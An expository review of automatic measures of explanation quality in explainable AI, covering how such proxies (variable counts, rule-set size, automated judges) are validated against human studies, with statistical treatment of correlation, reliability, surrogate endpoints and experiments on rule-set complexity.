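# Automatic measures of explanation quality and their validation against people

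## Why an automatic measure of explanation quality needs evidence from people

Often nobody can explain a machine-learning model's predictions by reading the model itself. A neural network may have millions of numerical parameters, and even a modest statistical model can combine its inputs in ways that are hard to follow. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build explanations of such models, such as a list of if-then rules, a picture with the influential pixels highlighted, or a sentence about what one part of a network responds to. To compare explanations, they often use an automatic measure, which is a score that a computer calculates without anyone having to read the explanation. It can be as simple as the number of rules in the list. Testing whether a better score goes with better human understanding requires evidence from people, which researchers have gathered for some scores but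 not others.

A hospital in Medellín, Colombia, provides a plain case. Sierra-Botero, Molina-Taborda and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Admission-Level Predictive Modeling for Prolonged Hospital Stay in Elderly Populations*, trained a model to predict, at admission, whether a patient would stay longer than seven days. They began with dozens of input variables (columns of the hospital's table, such as age group or main diagnosis) and kept nine. Going "from 52 to 9", they write, increased the model's interpretability. (Elsewhere in the paper the starting number is 79.)

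For that to be true, somebody would have to do something better with the nine-variable model than with the larger one. A bed manager might correctly predict its output for a new patient more often, notice sooner when it is wrong about a patient, or reach the same understanding in less time. The team measured none of these. They measured predictive accuracy and checked that the model's own weights agreed with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. Both results are about the model, and hospital staff are involved only as users in a planned future study.

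The claim may still be right, since nine variables are easier to keep in view than 52. But one of the nine is the main diagnosis, which has many categories. The method groups these categories and replaces each group with a number, the logarithm of the ratio of its share among long stays to its share among short stays. Anyone who wants to follow the model also has to follow the table of groups and their numbers, which the count of nine leaves out.

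Reducing a model's inputs can also have little to do with making it easier to understand. Shakhmatova, Kriukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-AF 13*, cut a model of heart-rhythm risk from 73 variables to 13, partly because doctors have no time to type in 73. The small model came out of the same automated pipeline as the large one, which stacks random forests, boosted trees and other learners on top of each other, so doctors still cannot work through the calculation by hand. The team fitted a separate linear score for that purpose.

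### Three levels of evaluation

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that humans can understand. The requirement that humans can understand the terms comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which calls a machine-learning system interpretable if it can explain itself to a person "in understandable terms". Under these definitions, the number of input variables is a proxy, meaning a quantity that researchers compute without human participants and use instead of measuring explanation quality directly.

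Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three categories by how closely they involve the people an explanation is for. Later surveys and textbooks have largely kept the categories' names.

In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do all or part of the real task with the explanation available. For instance, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher records whether the explanation helps them catch errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for this help to be compared with a demanding baseline, the help that an explanation written by another human would have given.

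A human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. In forward simulation, for example, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. This separates participants' understanding of the model from their knowledge of the subject.

A functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants. The researcher picks a formal definition of interpretability and measures models against it, for example by showing that one linear model is sparser (uses fewer variables) than another. The claim about the nine hospital variables rests on this kind of evaluation.

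### The argument for evidence first

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not set their case out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Interpretability is a matter of what a human can understand.
2. A formal definition, such as sparsity, only stands in for that.
3. Improving the stand-in improves interpretability only if the two are linked, for the kind of explanation and the kind of task in question.
4. Whether they are linked is a fact about people, and the formal definition cannot settle it.
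5. So a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about interpretability from the stand-in needs prior evidence from people.

The gap is at step 3. Let *s(e)* be the proxy score of an explanation *e*, and *h(e)* be how well people do with it. A researcher shows that *s* is higher for a new explanation than for an old one and concludes that *h* is higher too. That conclusion follows only if *h* tends to rise with *s* over the range in question, which further computation of *s* cannot establish. This premise is easy to overlook because, once somebody has written the proxy down, the remaining work is, as Doshi-Velez and Kim put it, "squarely an optimization problem", and progress on that problem looks the same whether or not *h* rises with *s*.

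Step 1 is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because not all research on model internals is for a reader who must act on it. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) strongly urge the field to adopt human-centred evaluation, but they mainly criticise methods presented as useful to somebody. They largely spare research that studies model internals to advance the science of deep learning.

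Faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, is a harder case. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds the explanation. When a model has learned nonsense from flawed data, a faithful explanation of it will look wrong to people. Faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model, and researchers disagree about whether people should judge it at all. Step 1 therefore does not cover a score presented only as a measure of faithfulness, but it does cover the further claim, which authors often make as well, that people will understand the model better.

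Doshi-Velez and Kim give two examples of sound functionally-grounded experiments, and they note that both assume earlier experiments with people. In the first, a researcher improves the predictive performance of a kind of model "already proven to be interpretable", which assumes human experiments on that model class. In the second, a researcher shows that a new method does better on a regularizer, a penalty used in training that pushes a model towards some property such as sparsity. This assumes that human experiments have shown the regularizer to be appropriate.

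The two assumptions differ in strength. To count a more accurate decision tree of about the same size as an improvement, a researcher needs only evidence that decision trees as a class are interpretable. To call a sparser model more interpretable, the researcher needs evidence that people do better as the number of variables falls, over the range in question. Sierra-Botero and colleagues make both assumptions. They chose logistic regression because it "offers high interpretability", and they counted the smaller number of variables as a further improvement.

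*A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an experiment that provides class-level evidence. It compared decision sets, which are groups of if-then rules that each apply independently, with decision lists, where the rules come in a fixed order. People understood the decisions more accurately and in less time with decision sets. This result is evidence for decision sets as a format, but it does not by itself support the claim that a set of six rules is better than a set of eight.

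### "Most appropriate", and the two exceptions

The wording in the 2017 paper is milder than the argument might suggest. The paper describes functionally-grounded evaluation as "most appropriate" for model classes or regularizers "that have already been validated, e.g. via human-grounded experiments". It may also be appropriate when a method is "not yet mature" or when experiments on people would be unethical.

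The phrase "most appropriate" does not rule out using a proxy on other occasions. The paper's closing advice, that the claim should match the evaluation, also allows for this. Researchers who claim only to have optimised a model class better, under a stated definition of interpretability, should test against that definition. By this standard, Sierra-Botero and colleagues could report a drop from 52 variables to nine without consulting anyone, but they also claim that the drop increased interpretability, which requires evidence from people.

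Later texts have both tightened and loosened Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says proxy evaluations "should only be considered in addition to human-grounded studies". *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an overview, calls them "most appropriate for early feasibility studies", but Doshi-Velez and Kim used "most appropriate" for validated proxies and treated early-stage work as one of the exceptions.

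The exception for immature methods has sensible reasons behind it. Nauta and colleagues cite a warning from human-computer interaction research that early user tests can kill a creative idea or promote a poor one. They also cite the point that small changes in settings can produce thousands of different explanations. That is far more than any group of participants could work through, so someone has to narrow them down first.

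But a researcher who uses an unvalidated proxy to narrow them down may discard the good ones. A method's immaturity makes it reasonable to postpone the human study, but it has no bearing on whether the proxy works. Doshi-Velez and Kim also do not say when a method counts as mature, so a method can be called "early" no matter how many papers have been published on it. The exception also fits the hospital model badly, since logistic regression is among the oldest tools in the field.

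The ethical exception covers fewer cases than it seems to. Giving doctors an untried explanation while they treat patients could do harm, and a review board might well refuse such an application-grounded experiment. But researchers can usually still ask the same doctors, or laypeople, to predict the model's output on old records with the names removed. Sometimes even this simpler task would be wrong, for instance if it made volunteers look at the abusive images a content filter sorts. A proxy may then be the only option, and a researcher can use it in good conscience, but its link to human understanding remains just as uncertain.

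### What proxies offer, and what face validity leaves open

Proxies are still useful. Experiments with people take money and time and usually need approval from an ethics board, and Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that this may be beyond a machine-learning researcher's resources. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of functionally-grounded metrics, adds that developers who judge their own system's explanations are prone to confirmation bias. A formula applies the same rule to every method and gives the same answer when another laboratory repeats the calculation, whereas Nauta and colleagues quote a complaint that the results of user studies are "rarely replicable or even comparable". Finally, unlike a panel of volunteers, a proxy can be built into the training process, so that a model learns to be both accurate and, say, compact.

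These advantages explain why there are so many proxies. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) cites a systematic review that found more than 400 evaluation metrics in 41 families. But these advantages come from calculation itself. For example, the number of letters in an explanation is easy to compute, objective and perfectly repeatable, but nobody would treat it as a measure of understanding without some further reason.

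Another reason often given for a measure is face validity, which means that the measure looks sensible on inspection. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that the usual notions of interpretability appear reasonable "because they are reasonable", and they accept face validity as a proper start. They object to stopping there, because face validity cannot settle whether all rule lists are equally interpretable, or whether a model that uses few variables is easier to understand than one that uses few prototypes (typical examples to which it compares new cases). Both models are sparse, but a single prototype can hold far more information than a single variable. Face validity also cannot settle whether a doctor at the bedside needs the same kind of explanation as a scientist with a week to spare.

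Two recent papers show that a sensible-looking measure can easily give an unclear result. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network whose predictions are weighted sums of learned rules, and calls each rule "simple to understand" because it has about two conditions on average. That seems fair for one rule, but on one of the paper's datasets a reader must inspect 19 rules on average to follow a single prediction. It is much less obvious that 19 short rules are easy to understand, and whether they are will depend on what the reader is trying to do.

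*TangledFeatures* (2025), which studies how to choose input variables for predicting the shape of a small molecule, reaches nearly the opposite judgement about compactness. LASSO, a standard method for producing sparse models, kept one of the smallest sets of variables in the comparison, but the paper finds that set limited in interpretability "despite its compactness", because many of the variables were redundant or meant little to a chemist. This finding rests on the paper's own reading of the molecule's structure, not on a test with chemists, so it does not refute the idea that fewer variables are better. Still, informed people can disagree about the same proxy, and then only an experiment will help.

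### What researchers do in practice

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers collect evidence from people in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. A second search narrowed these to 253 whose titles or abstracts suggested that people had taken part in an evaluation. Three readers scored each of the 253 and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included some kind of human study, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

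The figure is best read as a minimum, because nobody opened the other 18,001 papers. The second search required "human", "user" or a close variant right before a word from a short list: experiment, test, trial, evaluation, validation, feedback, interview. The list omits "participants", "survey" and "study", even though "user study" is the usual name for this kind of experiment. The search would therefore miss an abstract that mentions "a user study with 40 participants" and none of the listed phrases, as well as any paper that describes its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues allow for error and point out that even a ten-fold undercount would bring the share to only 7%.

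Other counts are higher than that allowance. Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020, and 22% of them included a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to answer the questions about each paper, and it agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. These conferences are selective and Scopus covers almost everything, so the counts do not flatly contradict each other. For papers that propose new methods at the main conferences, the share is probably closer to between a tenth and a fifth.

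| Count | Papers examined | Share with a human study | How the share was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 method papers, 2014–2020 | 22% | Reading by hand |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 conference papers, 2023–2024 | 11% | Questions to a language model |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in Scopus | 0.7% | Keyword search, then reading 253 papers |

Even by the higher figures, few papers test explanations with the people they are meant for. Of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found, 23% involved domain experts, or about one in twenty of all the papers. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few convincing-looking examples. Some of the human studies are also weak. Suh and colleagues found evaluations that did little more than ask participants whether the method was explainable, yes or no, and 13 of the 128 papers they examined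 did not report the number of participants.

A more basic problem with all three numbers is that they don't measure how many proxies have human evidence behind them. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked that somebody validate the proxy beforehand, not that every paper run its own human study. A paper with no participants can therefore meet their condition by building on an earlier experiment, and Suh and colleagues themselves wonder how to score such a paper. Conversely, a team can test its method on volunteers without ever checking whether its automatic score predicts how they do. Counting the validated proxies requires going through them one at a time.

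For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners: five research scientists at large technology companies, two doctoral students and two professors. All nine said that automated metrics and automated judges (models that grade another model's output) are increasingly popular for measuring explanation quality and for similar tasks. The sample is small, and three of the interviewees had no direct experience of evaluating explanations and spoke from related work such as judging translations or summaries. The industry scientists said that automated judges are almost always the default for open-ended text, because the work moves quickly and human annotation is rarely feasible.

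The same people were uneasy about the scores. One said that the most important problem was making sense of them. Another would trust a score "if the score is aligned with my judgment", which is face validity again, applied by one person to a handful of cases. One of the professors described a more careful routine, in which the team collects human annotations on a small part of the data and compares them with the automatic scores before relying on the scores for the rest.

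## How a measure is validated against people

The routine the professor described to Hossain and colleagues is a small-scale validation. A full validation works the same way, but how much it proves depends on choices the team makes before computing anything.

### From a stated use to a set of human scores

The team first states which decision the proxy will support. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) separates several claims that people often conflate when they call an automatic evaluation valid. A score can agree with human judgements of single outputs, it can rank whole systems as people would, or a change in the score after somebody alters a system can predict the change in the outcome that people care about. The paper is about software products, but the same distinctions apply to explanations. A hospital that wants to hide poor explanations from its staff needs agreement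 on single explanations, while a researcher choosing between two published methods needs the right ranking of methods. For the nine-variable hospital model, the score needs to predict whether people do better after somebody removes variables.

The team next chooses a human criterion. It could record people's accuracy or response time in forward simulation, or ask them how clear the explanation was. These outcomes can disagree, since a person may find a short explanation clear and still mispredict the model. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) reports no consensus on standard criteria. It describes one data set, PASTA, in which users rated explanations for faithfulness, robustness, complexity and objectivity. Evidence that a proxy predicts those ratings does not establish whether it also predicts accuracy in forward simulation.

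The explanations in the study have to vary widely. If every model in the sample has between seven and nine variables, the number of variables will hardly correlate with anything, even if going from 52 to nine makes a large difference. But a few very bad explanations can also produce a high correlation that is little evidence of how well the measure works on the competent ones. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed automatic metrics for generated text, which researchers have compared with human judgement for over two decades. The metrics were better at spotting poor systems than at separating medium from good ones, and they agreed less with people when comparing the top systems. A team should therefore cover the range in which it will use the measure and also report the correlation within the upper part of that range.

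The variety of the data used to build a measure can matter more than the amount. *AutoMetrics* (2025) presents a method for building metrics that match human ratings, and finds that about 80 human-labelled examples are enough for a moderate correlation with those ratings. When its developers used synthetic data from limited sources to get more examples, the resulting metrics could reflect quirks of the data set instead of the quality of the system.

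The team then collects the human data, and it matters who the people are. Several of the studies that Oliva and colleagues review found that metrics agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts, so validating a metric with laypeople may overstate how well it would agree with doctors. The number of people matters too. The first validation of RAGAS, a popular set of scores for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, used two annotators.

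Some teams validate a measure without people. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) validates a measure of explanation faithfulness against a panel of language models that stand in for human experts. The models agreed closely with each other (0.85 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement), but models with a shared bias would also agree closely. Schultzberg shows that such a bias can reverse a comparison. Suppose that 60% of an old method's explanations are good, and 50% of a new method's. A judge approves 90% of the good explanations from either method. It also wrongly approves 10% of the old method's bad explanations and 50% of the new method's, because the new method's are more fluently written. The judge then approves 58% of the old method's explanations and 70% of the new method's, and scoring more explanations would make these figures more precise without correcting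 the error.

### Correlation for single explanations and for whole methods

To compare the proxy with the human scores, researchers usually compute a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one score is plotted against the other. Spearman correlation first replaces each score with its rank, so it measures only how well the two scores agree on the order of the explanations. For example, four explanations might have proxy scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, while people who see them predict the model correctly 50%, 52%, 54% and 68% of the time. Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is the same, but Pearson correlation is 0.89 because the last increase is larger than the others. Spearman suits a team that only wants to pick the better of two explanations, while Pearson is more informative if equal steps in the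 proxy are supposed to mean equal steps in understanding.

Researchers can correlate the proxy and human scores of single explanations, or average each score by explanation method and correlate the averages. The two correlations can differ greatly. Suppose each method has a typical quality that affects both scores equally, with variance 1 across methods. Each explanation's proxy and human scores also deviate independently from that typical quality, each with variance 4. The correlation across single explanations is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Averaging 100 explanations per method cuts the variance of the deviations to 0.04, which raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.04) = 0.96.

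Both correlations are correct, but they support different uses. A researcher choosing a method can rely on the 0.96 for method averages, while a hospital trying to catch a single misleading explanation needs the 0.2 for individual explanations. The deviations are not necessarily participants' mistakes, because some may reflect real differences between explanations that the proxy doesn't capture. Oliva and colleagues report the same pattern for text metrics, which agree with people better about systems than about sentences. Averaging also leaves few points to correlate, since a study of six methods has only six averages, however many explanations people rated.

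### Noise in the human data

People are inconsistent, and their inconsistency lowers the correlation of even a perfect proxy. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between explanations and not from noise. Correlation is the covariance of two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Independent noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but widens the spread of the scores, so the quotient shrinks. The result is Spearman's attenuation formula:

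observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of human score)

Suppose a proxy has no measurement error (a reliability of 1) and a true correlation of 0.9 with understanding, while the human scores have a reliability of 0.64. The observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √0.64 = 0.72. If the true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would still be only 0.8. This is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any proxy could reach on these data, and it equals the square root of the human reliability when the proxy has no error. The observed 0.72 is 90% of the ceiling, but a reader who doesn't know the ceiling might think the result is mediocre.

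To estimate reliability, a team can split its participants into two groups and see how well the groups agree. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) did this with 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They divided the raters at random into groups of 12 and 13, averaged each group's ratings for every image, and correlated the two sets of averages. Over 20 such splits, the correlation was 0.50. Because half the raters give noisier averages than all 25, they applied the Spearman–Brown formula, which for two halves is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), and got a reliability of 0.67. The square root of this, about 0.82, is the ceiling on how well a measure can be expected to correlate with the average ratings. By the same formula, 50 raters would raise the reliability to about 0.80 and the ceiling to about 0.90, but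 adding more images would not raise the ceiling.

A proxy can be noisy as well. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained networks to predict the ratings, and the predictions changed somewhat each time they retrained the networks from a new random start. For the steadiest networks, whose predictions correlated at 0.91 between runs, this noise lowered the ceiling to 0.78. A language model that grades explanations differently on each run has the same problem, but a count of rules does not.

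Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the reliability, but this is risky. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, corrects an observed correlation of 0.70 to either 0.96 or 0.83, depending on the estimate of reliability. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* obtained corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Reporting the observed value next to the ceiling is safer, and collecting more ratings per explanation is better still. The formula also counts all disagreement between people as noise. If doctors and patients need different explanations, some of their disagreement reflects that difference, and the team should analyse the groups separately.

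A good correlation on the first data set is not enough, because a team that tried several proxies and kept the best has partly selected for luck. The last step is to use the proxy to predict human results for new explanations and then collect those results, as researchers did for the Machine Interpretability Score, a score for units in vision networks. The proxy should also predict better than simpler measures. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) cites a rule from psychological testing that a new measure is worth adding only if it improves prediction over the measures already available. For example, an elaborate score is unnecessary if the length of an explanation predicts understanding just as well.

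### Why correlation is not enough

Even a strong correlation on new data does not show what happens when somebody deliberately improves the score. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or fall ill can take years, so researchers often measure an earlier sign instead, called a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition, under which a valid test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. In practice, the surrogate has to predict the true endpoint, and once the surrogate's history is known, also knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction of a patient's risk.

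For explanations, this means that people should do equally well with all explanations that have the same proxy score, whichever method produced them. If readers struggle more with five-rule lists from one method than with five-rule lists from another, the number of rules fails the criterion, even if shorter lists are easier within each method. Prentice's definition also depends on which treatments are being compared. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when a trial compares blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when it compares drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the number of variables might be an adequate proxy for comparing two linear models but not for comparing different kinds of model.

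The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. Some patients have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing these would prevent sudden death. The trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, summarises the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the irregular beats.

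In operable breast cancer, doctors often give drugs before surgery, and some patients have no tumour left by the time of the operation. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reviews 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients whose tumour had disappeared later relapsed or had other serious events at less than half the rate of the others. But in a comparison of treatments rather than patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. The figure was 85% for another surrogate, survival without a relapse after surgery in one type of breast cancer.

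Buyse and colleagues give several reasons for such a gap, including confounding, which applies directly to explanations. Low-risk patients tend to do well on both measures, which produces a correlation even if changing one would not change the other. Similarly, on easy inputs, one obvious variable determines the model's output, so the explanation is short and people predict the output correctly. Explanation length will then correlate with people's accuracy across inputs, but cutting the explanation of a hard input to the same length may only remove what the reader needed.

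To rule this out, a study has to change explanations so that the proxy improves and check whether people then do better. One change is not enough, because its success could be peculiar to that change. Schultzberg asks for a collection of past changes, each with its effect on the score and on the outcome, and shows mathematically that the two effects can be unrelated across changes even when the score fully accounts for each change's effect on individual users. In 183 past experiments from the website Upworthy, the two effects were only weakly related, although both were measured precisely. The decision rule he derives would have sent all of those changes to a test with real users.

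Validation can also go out of date. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the disease progresses was once an excellent surrogate for survival. Across ten trials, treatment effects on time to progression explained 98% of the variation in treatment effects on survival. After more drugs became available for patients whose disease had progressed, the figure in a larger analysis was 46%.

### Selecting and optimising on a validated proxy

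Choosing explanations by their proxy score also selects for the proxy's error. Suppose the proxy is the sum of an explanation's quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy then correlates with quality at 1/√2, or about 0.71, which many researchers would consider a good result. If a team generates thousands of explanations and picks one with a score of 4, the expected quality of that explanation is 2, because quality and error contribute equally, on average, to a high score. In general, the expected quality is the score times the share of the proxy's variance that comes from quality.

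This kind of selection is still useful, because a quality of 2 is well above average. But it would be a mistake to report the 4, or to expect people to do as well as a 4 would imply. New human data on the selected explanations will show how far short of 4 they fall.

Optimisation is worse, because it can change the error. Suppose a new method adds 3 to the error of every explanation without changing its quality, for instance by imitating a style that raises the proxy score. The average score rises from 0 to 3, but people understand only as much as before. A score of 4 from this method implies an expected quality of only 0.5, since 3 of the 4 points come from the style and quality accounts for half of the remaining point. The original validation was sound for the explanations it sampled, but none of them had been tuned to the proxy.

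A team that starts to rely on its proxy may also stop collecting the data that would reveal such a change. If it tests only the doubtful cases with people, it gets no human results for the explanations that scored well. Schultzberg recommends also sending a random fraction of the approved cases to a human test. An explanation team could test a few randomly chosen high-scoring explanations with people each month.

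### Criterion validity and construct validity

In psychological measurement, a score has criterion validity if it agrees with a chosen outcome, such as accuracy in forward simulation, and construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. Most of the steps above test criterion validity, and a score can pass them without having construct validity.

In the image study by Re Depaolini and Hasson, raters judged both the authenticity and the technical quality of each image, and the two ratings correlated at 0.84. Two of the networks, both from the VGG family, predicted the authenticity ratings moderately well (correlations of 0.54 and 0.56), but mostly by tracking quality. The researchers found this using a partial correlation, which measures how strongly predicted and rated authenticity correlate after the part that quality predicts is removed from both.

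A proxy for explanation quality could track fluency. If people rate well-written explanations as clearer, the proxy will agree with their ratings and look valid, though it may measure only plausibility. Researchers can check for this by also collecting fluency ratings and testing whether the proxy still predicts understanding among equally fluent explanations. *AutoMetrics* tests its metrics for criterion and construct validity separately, but still advises domain experts to remove metrics with spurious correlations, because its automatic filter misses some.

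Some checks of construct validity are weaker than they look. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* took a good explanation, made it worse on one component of the measure at a time, and treated the drop in score as evidence of validity. But a score built from several components nearly always falls when one of them gets worse. A harder test would damage the explanation in ways shown to matter to readers, chosen without looking at the formula.

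## Size and complexity of rule sets and linear models

Researchers have long used counts of a model's parts as proxies for explanation quality, such as the number of variables in a linear model, rules in a rule set or levels in a decision tree. The count of nine variables in the Medellín hospital model is one such proxy. Several teams have tested these proxies by changing the count and recording what people then do, so the evidence goes beyond correlation.

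### Why smaller came to mean more interpretable

A person can only work through a model by hand if the model is small. For example, a decision set with 5,000 rules is much harder to simulate than one with five (Lage, Chen and colleagues, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, 2019). Research in psychology seemed to support this. Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and Feldman found in 2000 that how well people learn a concept is related to its Boolean complexity, roughly the length of the shortest logical formula for it.

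Counts are also easy to use as a regularizer. To get a small model *M*, a designer has the learning algorithm minimise

error(*M*) + λ × size(*M*)

where λ sets how much extra error the designer will accept to remove one part. If the error is the negative logarithm of the data's probability under the model, this is the same as searching for the most probable model, on the assumption that each extra part makes a model less probable in advance by a factor of e^−λ. The penalty therefore acts as a prior belief in small models. Nothing in the formula requires the prior to be about size, and one of the experiments below replaces size with a measurement of people.

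In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) describe the conventional wisdom that rule sets are more interpretable than other models, and that simpler rule sets are more interpretable than complex ones. Their position paper disputes the claim about simplicity. An earlier version (2018) explains that researchers rarely examined interpretability directly because they often equated it with having a tree or rule set.

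Miller's limit supports counting less than it seems to, because one of his items can be a chunk with several parts. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until the reader notices three American agencies in them, the CIA, FBI and NSA. Any count therefore depends on what the researcher treats as one part. Two small rule sets for predicting a long hospital stay show this. Both predict a short stay for every patient their rules do not cover.

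Set A:

- over 80 and lives alone → long stay
- over 80 and has a fracture → long stay
- has an infection and lives alone → long stay
- has an infection and has a fracture → long stay

Set B:

- over 80 or has an infection → "fragile"
- lives alone or has a fracture → "hard to discharge"
- fragile and hard to discharge → long stay

| Count | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 4 | 3 |
| Terms to the left of the arrows | 8 | 6 |
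| Newly defined concepts | 0 | 2 |
| Patient characteristics that appear more than once | 4 | 0 |

A team that penalises lines, terms or repetition would choose Set B, and a team that penalises new concepts would choose Set A. The two sets are equally accurate because they give the same prediction for every possible patient. To choose between them, someone has to find out which kind of complexity is harder for readers.

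### What slows readers of a rule set

Lage and colleagues ran six online experiments. They wrote decision sets by hand and told participants that a machine-learning system had produced them by studying aliens. In the recipe domain, the rules described which foods an alien liked in which settings, such as "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables". In the clinical domain, they described which drugs suited which symptoms. Participants had no prior knowledge of alien diets or diseases, so they had to rely on the rules. Each question was about a different alien.

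Participants did three tasks. In the simulation task, they chose a food or drug that the rules would recommend. In the verification task, they checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one observation, for example from "hoarse" to "anxious", would change the answer.

Each experiment varied one kind of complexity in one domain. The size experiments used 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms on the output side of each line. The concept experiments introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts and either named each one, as in Set B, or wrote it out in full inside the rule. The repetition experiments varied how often the relevant input conditions appeared, from two to five times. The team recorded response time, accuracy and a difficulty rating from 1 to 5, and used regression to estimate the effect of each addition.

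| One more … | Extra seconds, clinical | Extra seconds, recipe | Extra difficulty, clinical | Extra difficulty, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| line | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| output term | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

New concepts had the largest effect, which was statistically significant for both time and rated difficulty in both domains. Repetition had no significant effect on either measure. People rated the task significantly harder when there were more lines or output terms, but their effect on time is less certain. Lage and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving about 0.0008 for the 66 coefficients they report. They write that lines and output terms slowed people significantly only in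 the recipe domain, but the p-values in their table are below this threshold only in the clinical domain. The estimated effects are similar in both domains.

Taken at face value, these figures favour Set A. Its extra line would add about one second to a reader's response time, while the two concepts in Set B would add about twelve. This is only an illustration, since no participant compared such a pair. The design of the experiments also made concepts slow to process, because participants had to work through every new concept to reach the answer but could skim extra lines for the one that applied. The comparison is therefore partly between more reasoning and more searching.

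Naming a concept did not help either, although the team had expected it to save time. People answered 8 seconds faster in the recipe domain and 13 seconds faster in the clinical domain when the rule spelled out the concept instead of naming it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the longer report on the same experiments, suggests that readers may prefer working through one long line to looking up a definition and returning. The result might differ for concepts that are familiar or recur many times.

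None of the kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. The team had told participants to prioritise accuracy over speed, and thinks that any effect therefore appeared in response time instead. It analysed response times only for correct answers. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how long people take to answer correctly, but not about whether people in a hurry would make more mistakes with a complex rule set.

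Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, 150 for each experiment, but analysed only 367. They excluded nearly all the others for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who could handle formal rules after a short tutorial. Participants received a fixed payment and earned more per hour by finishing sooner, which may be another reason their ratings followed the time they took. The team wrote only one rule set for each combination of levels, so an apparent effect of size could come from some other peculiarity of that rule set.

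The order of the effects was nevertheless much the same across the three tasks and two domains, so the team suggested that common design principles may exist. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already reported a first version of the experiments, which used only verification. They found that lines and new concepts slowed people more than repeated terms. The two teams overlap almost completely, so this is not an independent replication. The method for learning decision sets that Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec proposed in 2016 penalises overlap between rules, which is close to penalising repeated terms. On this evidence, it would be better to penalise length and new concepts.

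### Counting operations across kinds of model

Lines and output terms exist only in rule sets. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, wanted a measure that would also apply to other models, so they counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one input. In a decision tree, each branch point takes three operations: one to look up a value, one to check whether the path ends there and one to choose a branch. The end of the path takes two more, so a path with five branch points takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32.

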